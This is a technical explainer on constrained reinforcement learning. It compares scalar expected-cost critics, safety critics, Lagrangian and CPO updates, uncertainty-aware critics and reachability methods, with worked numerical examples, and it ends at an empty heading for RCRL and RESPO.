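# How constrained reinforcement learning agents should represent safety: scalar critics and richer safety information

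## Constrained reinforcement learning and where safety information enters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program that controls a robot, a vehicle or a simulated character, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Constrained reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep some measure of harm, such as collisions or falls, within a limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm that learns to assemble a new product and might damage the plant around it or hurt someone working nearby. A designer could subtract points from the reward for each accident, but would then have to guess how many points to subtract. With a constraint, the designer specifies how much harm is tolerable, and the algorithm sets how heavily to weigh harm against reward.

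To respect such a limit, the agent needs to tell safe situations from dangerous ones. Most methods use one number for this, the expected total future cost. Some researchers think that one number discards too much information, and have built agents that use a forecast of danger, a full probability distribution or a running record of past cost. The disagreement is hard to judge because "one number" can mean the signal from the environment, the output of a learned predictor, or what the agent receives when it chooses an action.

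### States, policies and discounting

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in some state $s$ and takes an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$, and the agent receives a reward $r$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. For a wheeled robot crossing a room, the state might include its speed and the distances to nearby obstacles, the action might be a motor command, and the reward might measure progress towards a target. An episode is one run from start to finish.

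The agent tries to maximise its expected return. The return is the sum of rewards from now on, in which a reward $k$ steps ahead carries the weight $\gamma^k$:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons for using it: it keeps the sum of rewards finite when the task has no end, and it puts more weight on rewards that come soon. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the interaction ends at each step, so $\gamma = 0.95$ corresponds to a horizon of roughly 20 steps. Discounting is mostly a convenience for reward, but applying it to harm has the odd consequence that a crash in the distant future counts for less than the same crash now.

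A state is Markov if, given that state and the current action, the past adds nothing to a prediction of what comes next. A single camera image is usually not Markov, because a person who has just walked out of view can walk back in. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* explains that enlarging the state can always make it Markov, if necessary by including the entire history. Much of the dispute over safety inputs depends on whether the state is Markov. A forecast of danger that the agent computes from a Markov state contains no facts about the environment beyond those already in the state, but a record of the past may supply information that a non-Markov state leaves out.

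### Adding a cost and a limit

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with one or more added cost signals and a limit for each. Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the standard reference. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration and released Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks. Many of the field's experiments still use Safety Gym or its successor, Safety-Gymnasium.

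Write $c_i$ for the $i$-th cost and $d_i$ for its limit. A policy's expected cumulative cost has the same form as its expected return $J_R(\pi)$:

$$J_{C_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c_i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big]$$

The problem is then to

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The cost signal is often crude, equal to 1 at any step with a violation and 0 otherwise. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes two versions in Safety-Gymnasium. In the locomotion tasks, the cost is 1 whenever the robot exceeds a speed threshold. In the navigation tasks, it is the sum of several binary channels, each marking one type of violation. In the paper, episodes last up to 1,000 steps, with a budget (the limit on cumulative cost) of 25.

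A limit on expected cost constrains the average over episodes. Tetteh and Fleming imagine a policy that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, so it meets the budget of 25, although one episode in ten incurs four times that amount. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, make the same criticism of CMDP methods in general. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, identify seven common formulations, including stricter ones. Some cap the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and others require every episode to stay under the limit with probability one, or every step to stay under a threshold. The limit on expected cumulative cost remains one of the most popular.

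The formulation affects what the agent needs to know. Achiam and colleagues note that under mild conditions a CMDP has an optimal policy that is stationary, meaning it depends only on the current state. An agent with a limit on expected cost therefore does not, in principle, need to remember how much cost it has already incurred. This reasoning no longer holds when the limit applies to each episode separately.

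Tetteh and Fleming point out that the implementations they tested train on discounted cost, while the evaluation sums cost without discounting, so researchers judge the agent on a slightly different quantity from the one it learns to control.

### The cost critic and the safety critic

An agent that learned only from the totals of complete episodes would struggle to work out which action had been the mistake. So it learns a cost critic, a function (nowadays a neural network) that predicts the expected future cumulative cost from a state and an action under the current policy. The cost critic satisfies a Bellman equation, which relates its value at one step to its value at the next:

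$$Q_C^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[c(s,a,s') + \gamma\, Q_C^{\pi}(s',a')\big], \quad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')$$

In words, the expected cost from the current state is the cost of this step plus the discounted expected cost from the next state. To train the critic with this equation, the algorithm takes a recorded transition, adds the observed cost to the critic's discounted prediction for the next state, and moves the prediction for the original state towards that sum. *Safety Modulation* (2025) explains one difference from ordinary Q-learning. Q-learning builds its target from the next action with the highest value, but the agent is not trying to maximise cost, so a cost critic's target has to use the action the policy would take.

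A safety critic predicts something narrower, the probability of a violation at some later point. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, start from an indicator $I(s)$ that equals 1 in a failure state, such as a fallen robot, and 0 elsewhere. Their critic satisfies

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big].$$

The critic's value is 1 at a failure, where the recursion stops; before that, it is the discounted estimate at the next state. Srinivasan and colleagues use this critic as a filter, so the agent never samples an action whose predicted failure probability exceeds a threshold. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) takes a similar approach with a critic trained to overestimate risk. The agent draws up to 100 candidate actions from the policy and executes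 the one with the lowest predicted risk, even if none falls below the threshold.

The cost critic and the safety critic are equivalent in one special case, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues rely on. If the cost is 1 at a failure and the episode ends there, the total cost of an episode is either 0 or 1, and without discounting its expected value is the probability of failure. The two critics differ when an agent can commit many violations in one episode, because an expected cost of 5 might mean five certain violations or a one-in-twenty chance of a hundred. Papers use these names inconsistently. *Safety Modulation*, for example, uses "safety critic" for a function that predicts cumulative cost, which is a cost critic as defined above.

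### The multiplier

The usual way to make cost count in the policy's training is a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, a weight on cost that the algorithm adjusts as it goes. With one constraint, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big),$$

and after each batch of experience the algorithm updates the weight with a small step size $\eta$:

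$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

The multiplier rises while cost is over the limit and falls while cost is under it. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls it a learned price of violating the constraint and gives the example of a drone that provides network coverage. Compared with the policy's average action, flying to a busy spot at high power gives 5.2 more reward but 1.4 more latency cost, while hovering gives 2.8 more reward and 0.2 more cost. With a multiplier of 4, flying nets 5.2 − 4 × 1.4 = −0.4 and hovering nets 2.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 2.0, so training shifts the policy towards hovering.

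An algorithm can train a single network on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost instead of using a separate cost critic. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) uses this design as a baseline and points out that after a large change in $\lambda$ the whole value function has to adapt, which is slow. With separate predictors for reward and cost, $\lambda$ is used only when the algorithm combines their predictions.

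The multiplier carries even less safety information than the critic. Its update depends only on $J_C(\pi) - d$. Tetteh and Fleming observe that two policies with the same mean cost therefore change it by the same amount, however differently their costs are spread over episodes.

### Three places where safety can be a single number

Suppose a robot knocks over a vase and enters a forbidden zone at the same step. If the environment adds its violation channels together, it outputs a cost of 2, which does not identify either violation. A CMDP does not require the channels to be summed. Bista gives the drone network four separate costs, for late packets, low batteries, drones too close together and radio interference, and each could have its own limit and critic. When designers do merge the channels, they do so before learning starts, so even a much better critic could not recover the missing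 information from the cost alone.

A cost critic returns one number for each state and action, but its input is the whole state, including every position, speed and distance reading. It can return 0.1 when only one of two obstacles is near and 0.6 when both are, if experience shows this. The scalar output limits how much the critic conveys about a situation, but not which features it can take into account. Some methods keep the input and change the output. They may predict a reachability value, which is the worst violation along the future trajectory instead of the sum of costs. Others use a distributional critic, which predicts the whole distribution of future cost, so the algorithm can penalise conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction of outcomes.

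In the standard design, the policy receives the state but no safety number. The cost critic affects the policy only through training, by changing which actions the algorithm reinforces. Filters like the one in *Learning to be Safe* are a partial exception, since the critic stays in use while the agent acts. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) appends a steps-to-cost forecast to the state, which is a predicted distribution over how many steps remain until the next violation. Other methods append the remaining budget, the unspent part of an episode's cost limit. In both cases, the fair comparison is between the state alone and the state plus safety information, not between a rich representation and a single number.

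Mani and colleagues motivate their forecast by arguing that a simple scalar is not expressive enough, and they cite the critics of Srinivasan and Bharadhwaj as examples. Those critics output a scalar, but the agents that used them still had the full state as input.

### Three states with the same expected cost

A small example with three states, each with one possible future cost, helps distinguish these places.

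| State | What lies ahead | Expected cost, no discount | Expected cost, γ = 0.9 | Probability of any violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% chance of a cost of 1 at the next step | 0.1 | 0.09 | 10% |
| B | 10% chance of a cost of 1 ten steps ahead | 0.1 | 0.035 | 10% |
| C | 1% chance of a cost of 10 at the next step | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1% |

Without discounting, a perfect cost critic gives all three states the same score. With a discount factor of 0.9, a cost one step ahead has a weight of 0.9 and a cost ten steps ahead has a weight of $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, so B's score drops to 0.035. This separates B from A, but B now has the same score as a state with a 3.9% chance of a cost of 1 at the next step. A and C have the same score at every discount factor because their costs occur at the same step.

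Whether the ties matter depends on what the designer wants. A limit on expected cost treats A and C as equally bad by definition, so an agent that is indifferent between them is behaving as the CMDP specifies. A designer who would accept ten small costs but not one large one has specified the wrong constraint. B is tied with A but leaves ten steps in which to brake or turn. Its 10% already accounts for whatever evasive action the current policy takes, so the extra time is valuable only if a better policy could make more use of it.

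If the environment emits only zeros and ones, the cost of 10 in state C is recorded as 1, so the expected cost falls to 0.01 and C looks ten times safer than A. A distributional critic trained on that signal would make the same error, because the signal omits the size of the cost. A safety critic also ranks C as ten times safer, because it predicts whether a violation will happen and not how bad it will be. The policy receives the state itself, so it can learn a different action in each of A, B and C even when the critic scores them alike. It learns from how the critic ranks the available actions within a state.

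### What "compound risk" can mean

People who doubt that one number is enough to represent safety often say that real danger is compound, which can mean at least three different things.

In the most literal case, several hazards occur at once. Bista gives the example of two drones that are each safe alone but unsafe together, because they may collide, interfere with each other's signals or overload a shared link. Adding up each drone's individual danger would miss this. A cost based on the distance between the drones would catch it, and so could a single critic whose input includes both positions.

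Danger can also accumulate over time. With a cost budget of 25, no single violation exceeds the limit, but the running total can. A critic forecasts only the cost still to come, so *Safety Modulation* adds the cost so far to estimate the total for the episode.

Mani and colleagues instead want a safety representation to reflect the risk of exploring from a state, the uncertainty in how the environment will respond and the ambiguity over which actions the policy will choose next. All of these can arise with a single obstacle. The 10% risk in state A might come from a slippery floor or from a half-trained policy that sometimes steers the wrong way. The expected cost is 0.1 in both cases, but more training would remove the danger caused by the policy and might do little about the floor.

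### Where the views part

One of the four questions that divide the proposals is whether an added input carries new information. If the state is already Markov, a forecast that a network computes from it adds no information in the strict sense. The forecast might still make learning easier by giving the policy a feature that it would otherwise have to learn from rare failures. The cost incurred so far does add information, since a robot's position and speed do not reveal it.

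Another question is whether one number can capture several hazards acting together. For the reasons above, the answer may differ between a merged cost signal and a scalar critic that takes the whole state as input.

Researchers also disagree about whether richer safety information prevents the worst episodes. An agent that can predict a rare, high-cost episode may be able to avoid it. But the task may offer no rewarding behaviour without such episodes, and then better prediction changes little.

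Whether reported gains carry over to other algorithms, data and tasks remains an open question. Results that look comparable often aren't. For example, Mani and colleagues report results on a navigation task named PointGoal1, in which a simple robot has to reach a goal among hazards, with a cost limit of 10. Tetteh and Fleming also report results on a task with that name, but they set the limit at 25.

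## The case for a single expected-cost critic

Few papers argue outright for a single cost critic because it is the default design. The case for it comes partly from older theory, which implies that an agent does not need memory to meet a limit on expected cost, and partly from recent work that repairs the critic instead of replacing it.

### Why a policy without memory can be optimal

For discounted costs in a finite problem, the argument in Altman's 1999 book counts how often a policy $\pi$ takes each action in each state, with later steps weighted less:

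$$\rho^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

This quantity is the occupation measure. Expected return is the sum over all states and actions of $\rho^{\pi}(s,a)$ times the reward, and expected cost is the same sum with cost in place of reward. Any policy $\pi$, even one that remembers the whole episode, has a memoryless copy that picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\rho^{\pi}(s,a) / \sum_{a'} \rho^{\pi}(s,a')$. The copy has the same occupation measure, and therefore the same expected return and expected cost, so remembering the episode gives no advantage. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* establishes this result for countably many states and actions, and computes an optimal memoryless policy with a linear programme.

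The optimal policy may have to randomise. Suppose a robot chooses once per episode between a fast route (reward 10, cost 40) and a slow one (reward 4, cost 10), and the limit on expected cost is 25. If it always takes the same route, it must take the slow one, and it earns 4. If it tosses a fair coin to choose, its expected cost is 25 and it earns 7 on average. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with $M$ constraints an optimal policy needs at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic policy, which here means one extra action. Half of the robot's episodes then have a cost of 40, which a limit on expected cost allows.

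The result also needs reward and cost to share a discount factor. If they don't, according to *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards*, some optimal policy still becomes stationary after a certain step, but its earlier choices can depend on the time. Dufour and Piunovskiy (2013), in *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes Under Constraints*, prove an undiscounted version under some technical conditions. Deep reinforcement learning often mixes discounted and undiscounted totals. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, define return with a discount but apply the limit to each episode's undiscounted cost, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover their agents.

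### What one number can express, and how to check it

A scalar critic takes the whole state as input, so it can learn that two hazards are worse together than their separate costs suggest, if its training data include enough cases where both occur at once.

The critic's output is also easy to audit, because it has the same units as the limit. An engineer can run the policy for 1,000 episodes, average the total cost (discounted, if the critic was trained that way) and compare the result with both the prediction and the limit. Checking a predicted distribution takes more data. Only ten of those 1,000 episodes fall in the worst 1%, so they would give only a rough estimate of costs in that tail.

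### The training loop

The loop that Stooke and colleagues describe goes as follows. The numbers use a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost limit of 25.

1. The agent runs its current policy and records the rewards and costs. Suppose the mean cost per episode is 45.
2. The algorithm updates the multiplier. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, list a starting value of 0.001 and a step size of 0.035. A plain gradient step with these settings gives $\lambda = 0.001 + 0.035 \times (45 - 25) = 0.701$.
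3. For each recorded action, the algorithm estimates a cost advantage, which is how much more future cost the action leads to than the policy's average action in that state. The simplest estimate is $\hat{A}_C = c + \gamma V_C(s') - V_C(s)$, where $V_C$ is a cost critic that scores states. If the critic predicts a cost of 3 from the current state, the action incurs a cost of 1, and the critic predicts 4 from the next state, then $\hat{A}_C = 1 + 0.99 \times 4 - 3 = 1.96$. The reward advantage $\hat{A}_R$ has the same form. Suppose it is 1.
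4. The algorithm changes the policy in proportion to $(\hat{A}_R - \lambda \hat{A}_C)/(1+\lambda)$. With the old multiplier this came to about 1.0, so training would have made the action more likely. With the new multiplier it is −0.22, so training makes the action less likely. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ keeps a large multiplier from causing a destructively large step.
5. The algorithm fits the reward critic and the cost critic to the new data, and the loop starts again. If the next batch has a mean cost of 20, the multiplier falls to $0.701 + 0.035 \times (20 - 25) = 0.526$.

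Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, derive the same combination of advantages differently. They look for the best policy that meets the limit and stays close to the old policy. The solution multiplies each action's old probability by $\exp\big((A_R - \lambda A_C)/\tau\big)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1, where $\tau$ controls how far the policy may move. With $\tau = 1$, the factor for the action above is 2.7 under the old multiplier and 0.69 under the new one.

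The cost advantage is a difference between predictions, so if the critic is wrong by the same amount everywhere, the policy update hardly changes. Errors that make a dangerous action look better than a safe one are much more harmful.

### CPO and PID-Lagrangian methods

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, has no slowly adjusted multiplier. At each update it looks for the policy with the highest expected reward advantage, subject to two conditions. The predicted cost has to stay within the limit, and the new policy has to stay within a "trust region", a small average distance $\delta$ from the old one. The prediction uses the cost critic:

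$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \le d$$

Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost of the new policy is at most

$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. The bound is loose. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, typical settings, the second term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. Even if $\epsilon$ is only 0.1, the bound permits 140 above the limit, and an agent that committed a violation at every single step would have a discounted cost of only 100. CPO also solves its update approximately. Zhang and colleagues list errors from sampling, from the Taylor approximations and from inverting a very large matrix indirectly, and say that CPO often needs extra steps to recover from violations. Researchers still build on the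 scheme, for example in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

Simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better in Ray, Achiam and Amodei's Safety Gym benchmark, but their costs tend to overshoot the limit and then oscillate around it. Stooke and colleagues trace this to the multiplier update. It adds up past violations, which control engineers call integral control, so the multiplier is still rising when cost has started to fall. Their PID-Lagrangian method adds a proportional term, which responds to the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to a rise in cost:

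$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current excess over the limit, $I$ is the accumulated excess, $\partial$ is the latest increase in cost (or zero if cost fell), and the three $K$ values are tuning constants. In a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons among hazards, the proportional term damped the oscillations at cost limits from 50 to 200 while reward stayed high. Raising $K_I$ alone also removed the oscillations, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and the robot received less reward.

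The PID-Lagrangian results, which concern only mean cost, are evidence for the single critic. Stooke and colleagues greatly reduced violations during training without changing what the critic predicts, so at least some of the earlier failures came from how the algorithm used that prediction.

### Why cost critics underestimate

When an agent exceeds its limit, a defender of the cost critic can argue that the critic estimated the expected cost badly, and that a richer kind of prediction would not have fixed that. Gao and colleagues make this argument, attributing many violations during training to cost critics that underestimate the cost.

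The bias comes from choosing the minimum of several noisy estimates. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower estimate is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate is almost always 8. A cost critic's training target uses the action the policy would take, not an explicit minimum. But while the agent is over its cost limit, the policy update favours actions with low estimated costs, some of which are low by chance. Bellman updates then spread the error to earlier states.

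Gao and colleagues measured the bias by comparing the critics' estimates with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes. The critics in both CPO and the PID-Lagrangian method consistently underestimated cost across the tested environments. I don't think this comparison establishes the cause of the bias, since a critic that lags behind a changing policy could also underestimate cost.

Their remedy, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), keeps a memory of states in which the previous policy incurred a cost. During training, MICE compares each new state $s$ with its ten nearest neighbours $m_i$ in the memory and computes an extra "intrinsic" cost:

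$$c^I = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\xi}{\ell_i^2 + \xi}}, \qquad \xi = 0.001$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the distance between compressed versions of $s$ and $m_i$. A neighbour identical to the new state contributes 1 to the sum, and one at a distance of 0.1 contributes only 0.09. The critic trains on the real cost plus $\beta c^I$, so its estimates rise near unsafe states the agent has already visited. MICE raises the weight $\beta$ when the critic's estimates fall below the costs measured along sampled trajectories, and lowers it when they are too high. It also shrinks $\beta$ over time so that the critic can converge to the true expected cost.

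Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, using a cost limit of 25 and six random seeds. MICE had fewer violations than the baselines, with similar or better reward, and its estimation bias shrank towards zero. On the running tasks it stayed within the limit throughout training, as did Sauté and Simmer, two methods that add a safety budget to the state, and it earned more reward than either. That result favours the single critic, but the paper describes its plotted costs as discounted. If the limit of 25 applies to discounted cost, it would allow about 250 violations spread evenly over 1,000 steps.

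Two further comparisons test whether the memory matters. Gao and colleagues replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, which reduced reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. Raising every estimate therefore did not work as well as raising the right ones. This is a weak test, though, because a constant barely changes how the critic ranks actions. For a stronger test, they trained two cost critics and used the higher estimate, which reduced the bias but did not remove it.

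MICE outputs one number and gives the policy no extra input, but it uses a richer record of danger during training. Its success therefore supports having the critic output a scalar, but does not show that costs alone are enough to train that critic well.

### Adding caution where the critic is uncertain

Another way to counter underestimation is to raise all cost estimates, as Bharadhwaj and colleagues' conservative safety critics do. The agent may then avoid so much that it stops making progress. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) try to limit this caution to where it is needed. Their Uncertain Safety Critic scores its uncertainty about each recorded action by how strongly that sample could influence its parameters. The score sets the weight of a conservative term in training, and the weight doubles if the predicted cost is above the batch average. For the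 most uncertain samples, the method also builds artificial targets from nearby predictions that are less uncertain.

The table gives the mean reward and mean cost per episode that Bethell and colleagues report for three critics.

| Task | Cost limit | Standard critic: reward / cost | Conservative critic: reward / cost | Uncertain critic: reward / cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CarGoal1 | 1.0 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
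| CarGoal2 | 5.0 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5.0 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 5.0 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 5.0 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The new critic has the highest reward of the three critics on four of the six tasks, but its mean cost exceeds the limit on four. The abstract's roughly 40% reduction in violations matches a comparison with an unconstrained agent on CarButton1. On that task, both other critics had slightly lower costs than the new one.

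Bethell and colleagues also checked the critics' maps of predicted cost against the true hazards in CarGoal2. The error in the gradient, the direction in which cost rises, was 0.58 for the standard critic, 1.95 for the conservative one and 0.10 for theirs. A more accurate critic seems to have improved the agent's reward more than its compliance with the cost limit.

Li, Zanger and colleagues (2026), in *COP-Q*, estimate uncertainty from disagreement within a small group of critics, each of which predicts both reward and safety. Taking a pessimistic estimate of each separately can be too cautious when the errors are negatively correlated, because reward is then likely to be higher than predicted where safety is lower. COP-Q leaves the pessimism about safety alone and uses the correlation $\rho$ to adjust the reward estimate. In the tasks where a fall ends the episode, it subtracts

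$$\frac{\beta\,\sigma_r}{\sqrt{2}}\Big(\rho + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\Big)$$

from the mean reward estimate, where $\sigma_r$ measures the critics' disagreement about reward and $\beta$ sets the overall level of caution. With $\beta = \sigma_r = 1$, the deduction is 0.71 if the errors are uncorrelated and 0.36 if $\rho = -0.41$, the average correlation that Li and colleagues found for a simulated humanoid.

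The humanoid trained with COP-Q fell in 31 of 1,000 test episodes on average, compared with 912 to 970 for the three baselines. The gains were smaller for a one-legged hopper (7 falls compared with 16 to 253), and a four-legged robot showed no clear improvement. In these tasks, the safety signal combined staying upright with forward speed. When Li and colleagues used a binary signal for staying upright alone, COP-Q lost its safety advantage over independent critics, and training became unstable for the hopper and the humanoid. The critics' safety estimates differed too little for the method to estimate the correlation reliably. This is a serious limitation because many cost signals are binary.

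On four navigation tasks with sparse costs and a limit of 10 per episode, COP-Q's final costs were below or close to the limit. Two methods with independently cautious cost critics incurred almost no cost but earned much less reward. COP-Q earned about as much reward as ORAC, which uses a distributional cost critic, on three of the four tasks. A scalar cost estimate can therefore compete with a predicted distribution on mean cost and reward, at least when the algorithm handles the estimate's uncertainty carefully.

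### Putting the penalty inside the reward

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, go further and argue that an agent needs no separate cost signal, because a large enough penalty in the reward will make it safe. They define a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state, and derive how large the penalty has to be:

$$\bar{R}_{\text{MIN}} = \min\Big\{R_{\text{MIN}},\ (R_{\text{MIN}} - R_{\text{MAX}})\,\frac{D}{C}\Big\}$$

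Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that any penalty for an unsafe ending harsher than the threshold $(R_{\text{MIN}} - R_{\text{MAX}})D/C$ makes the optimal policy safe, whatever the other rewards are. $R_{\text{MIN}}$ and $R_{\text{MAX}}$ are the lowest and highest rewards in the task. The diameter $D$ is the longest expected time to finish under any policy that is guaranteed to finish. The controllability $C$ measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. If an agent gets −0.1 per step and +1 at the goal, and the diameter is 20, the threshold is $-1.1 \times 20 = -22$ when $C = 1$ and −44 when $C = 0.5$.

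The proof applies to undiscounted tasks in which the agent has to reach an end state and every unsafe state ends the episode. It also requires $C$ to be above zero. $C$ is zero whenever two different policies are equally safe from every starting state, which can happen when there are two harmless routes to the goal. The practical algorithm sets the penalty to the gap between the lowest and highest values the agent has estimated so far, which avoids calculating $C$ and $D$.

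Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested this on a version of PointGoal1 in which any collision ends the episode. Their agent failed far less often than CPO and a Lagrangian method, both run with a cost limit of zero, but it earned less reward. They acknowledge that the method does not cover unsafe states the agent can leave, and treats all unsafe states as equally bad, so breaking a vase counts the same as hitting a baby.

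The case for a single cost critic doesn't depend on this stronger claim. Constrained reinforcement learning already departs from it by keeping cost separate from reward. The robot with two routes shows why the separation matters. The fast route is always best if each unit of cost subtracts less than 0.2 from the reward, and the slow route is best if it subtracts more. At exactly 0.2 both routes score 2, so no fixed weighting singles out the even mix that earns the most within the limit. The same difficulty arises in the monitoring problem used to motivate recording past cost. A multiplier that responds to measured cost can at least push the agent back towards the limit when it drifts away.

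## The case for changing what the critic predicts

A designer can keep the separate cost critic and still object to what it predicts. Expected cumulative cost adds up the costs within an episode and then averages over possible episodes, and either step can hide a danger. In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) object to the adding up, because a car has to keep a safe distance at every moment and a good average distance does not prevent a collision at a single step. This objection leads to critics that predict the worst violation ahead, or whether the agent can still avoid one. Other researchers object to the averaging, because it lets many harmless episodes offset a disastrous one. Their objection leads to critics that predict the whole distribution of future cost.

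### Safe now, but unable to stop

Reachability methods, which come from control engineering, start from a constraint function $h(s)$ that is positive when the state violates the constraint and zero or negative otherwise. The size of $h$ gives the severity of the violation or the safety margin. For a car approaching an obstacle, $h$ can be minus the distance to the obstacle. A binary cost signal records only whether $h$ is positive.

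The reachability value is the worst value of $h$ from now on, if the agent acts as safely as possible:

$$V(s) = \max\Big(h(s),\ \min_{a} V(s')\Big)$$

The worst violation is either the present one or the worst one still to come. The equation assumes deterministic dynamics, so each action leads to one next state $s'$. Replacing the minimum over actions with a fixed policy's action makes $V$ the reachability value of that policy.

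A state with $h(s) \le 0$ is safe now. The feasible set is smaller and contains the states with $V(s) \le 0$, from which the agent can satisfy the constraint forever. Each policy has its own feasible set, and the largest contains every state from which at least one policy stays safe.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 6 metres per second, one starting 15 metres from an obstacle and the other 10 metres from it. Each car can slow by at most 2 metres per second every second. In a simple model with one-second steps, a car that brakes fully travels 6, 4 and then 2 metres before it stops.

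| Second | Speed (m/s) | First car: distance (m) | First car: h | Second car: distance (m) | Second car: h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 | 15 | −15 | 10 | −10 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | −9 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 | −2 | 2 |

Both cars are safe at the start, but no action can save the second. The first has a reachability value of −3 because it stops with 3 metres to spare. The second has a value of 2 in every row because the recursion carries the final overrun back to when the obstacle was still 10 metres away. The first car's safety also depends on its policy. A policy that slows the car by only 1 metre per second each second needs 21 metres to stop, so the 15-metre start lies in the largest feasible set but outside that policy's own feasible set.

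An accurate cost critic would also distinguish the two cars, predicting zero for the first and a positive cost for the second. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) prove in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a policy's expected cumulative cost is zero exactly when the policy never violates the constraint. Unlike the cost, the reachability value also shows how close a safe trajectory comes to a violation. Stopping 3 metres short gives −3 and stopping 300 metres short gives −300, while the cost is 0 in both cases. An agent can therefore use near misses to learn where the danger begins, provided that someone can supply $h$.

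The recursion needs a modification before a network can learn from it. A critic that outputs 100 for every state satisfies the equation perfectly as long as $h$ never exceeds 100, so the equation alone does not pin down the answer. Rao and colleagues trace the usual remedy to work from 2019, which added a discount factor:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\Big(h(s),\ \min_a V(s')\Big)$$

This version has a single solution, but it mixes the present margin into the forecast. The second car's starting value drops from 2 to 1.8 with $\gamma = 0.99$ and to 0.1 with $\gamma = 0.9$. With $\gamma = 0.8$ it is −1.6, which places a doomed car in the feasible set.

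### RCRL and RESPO

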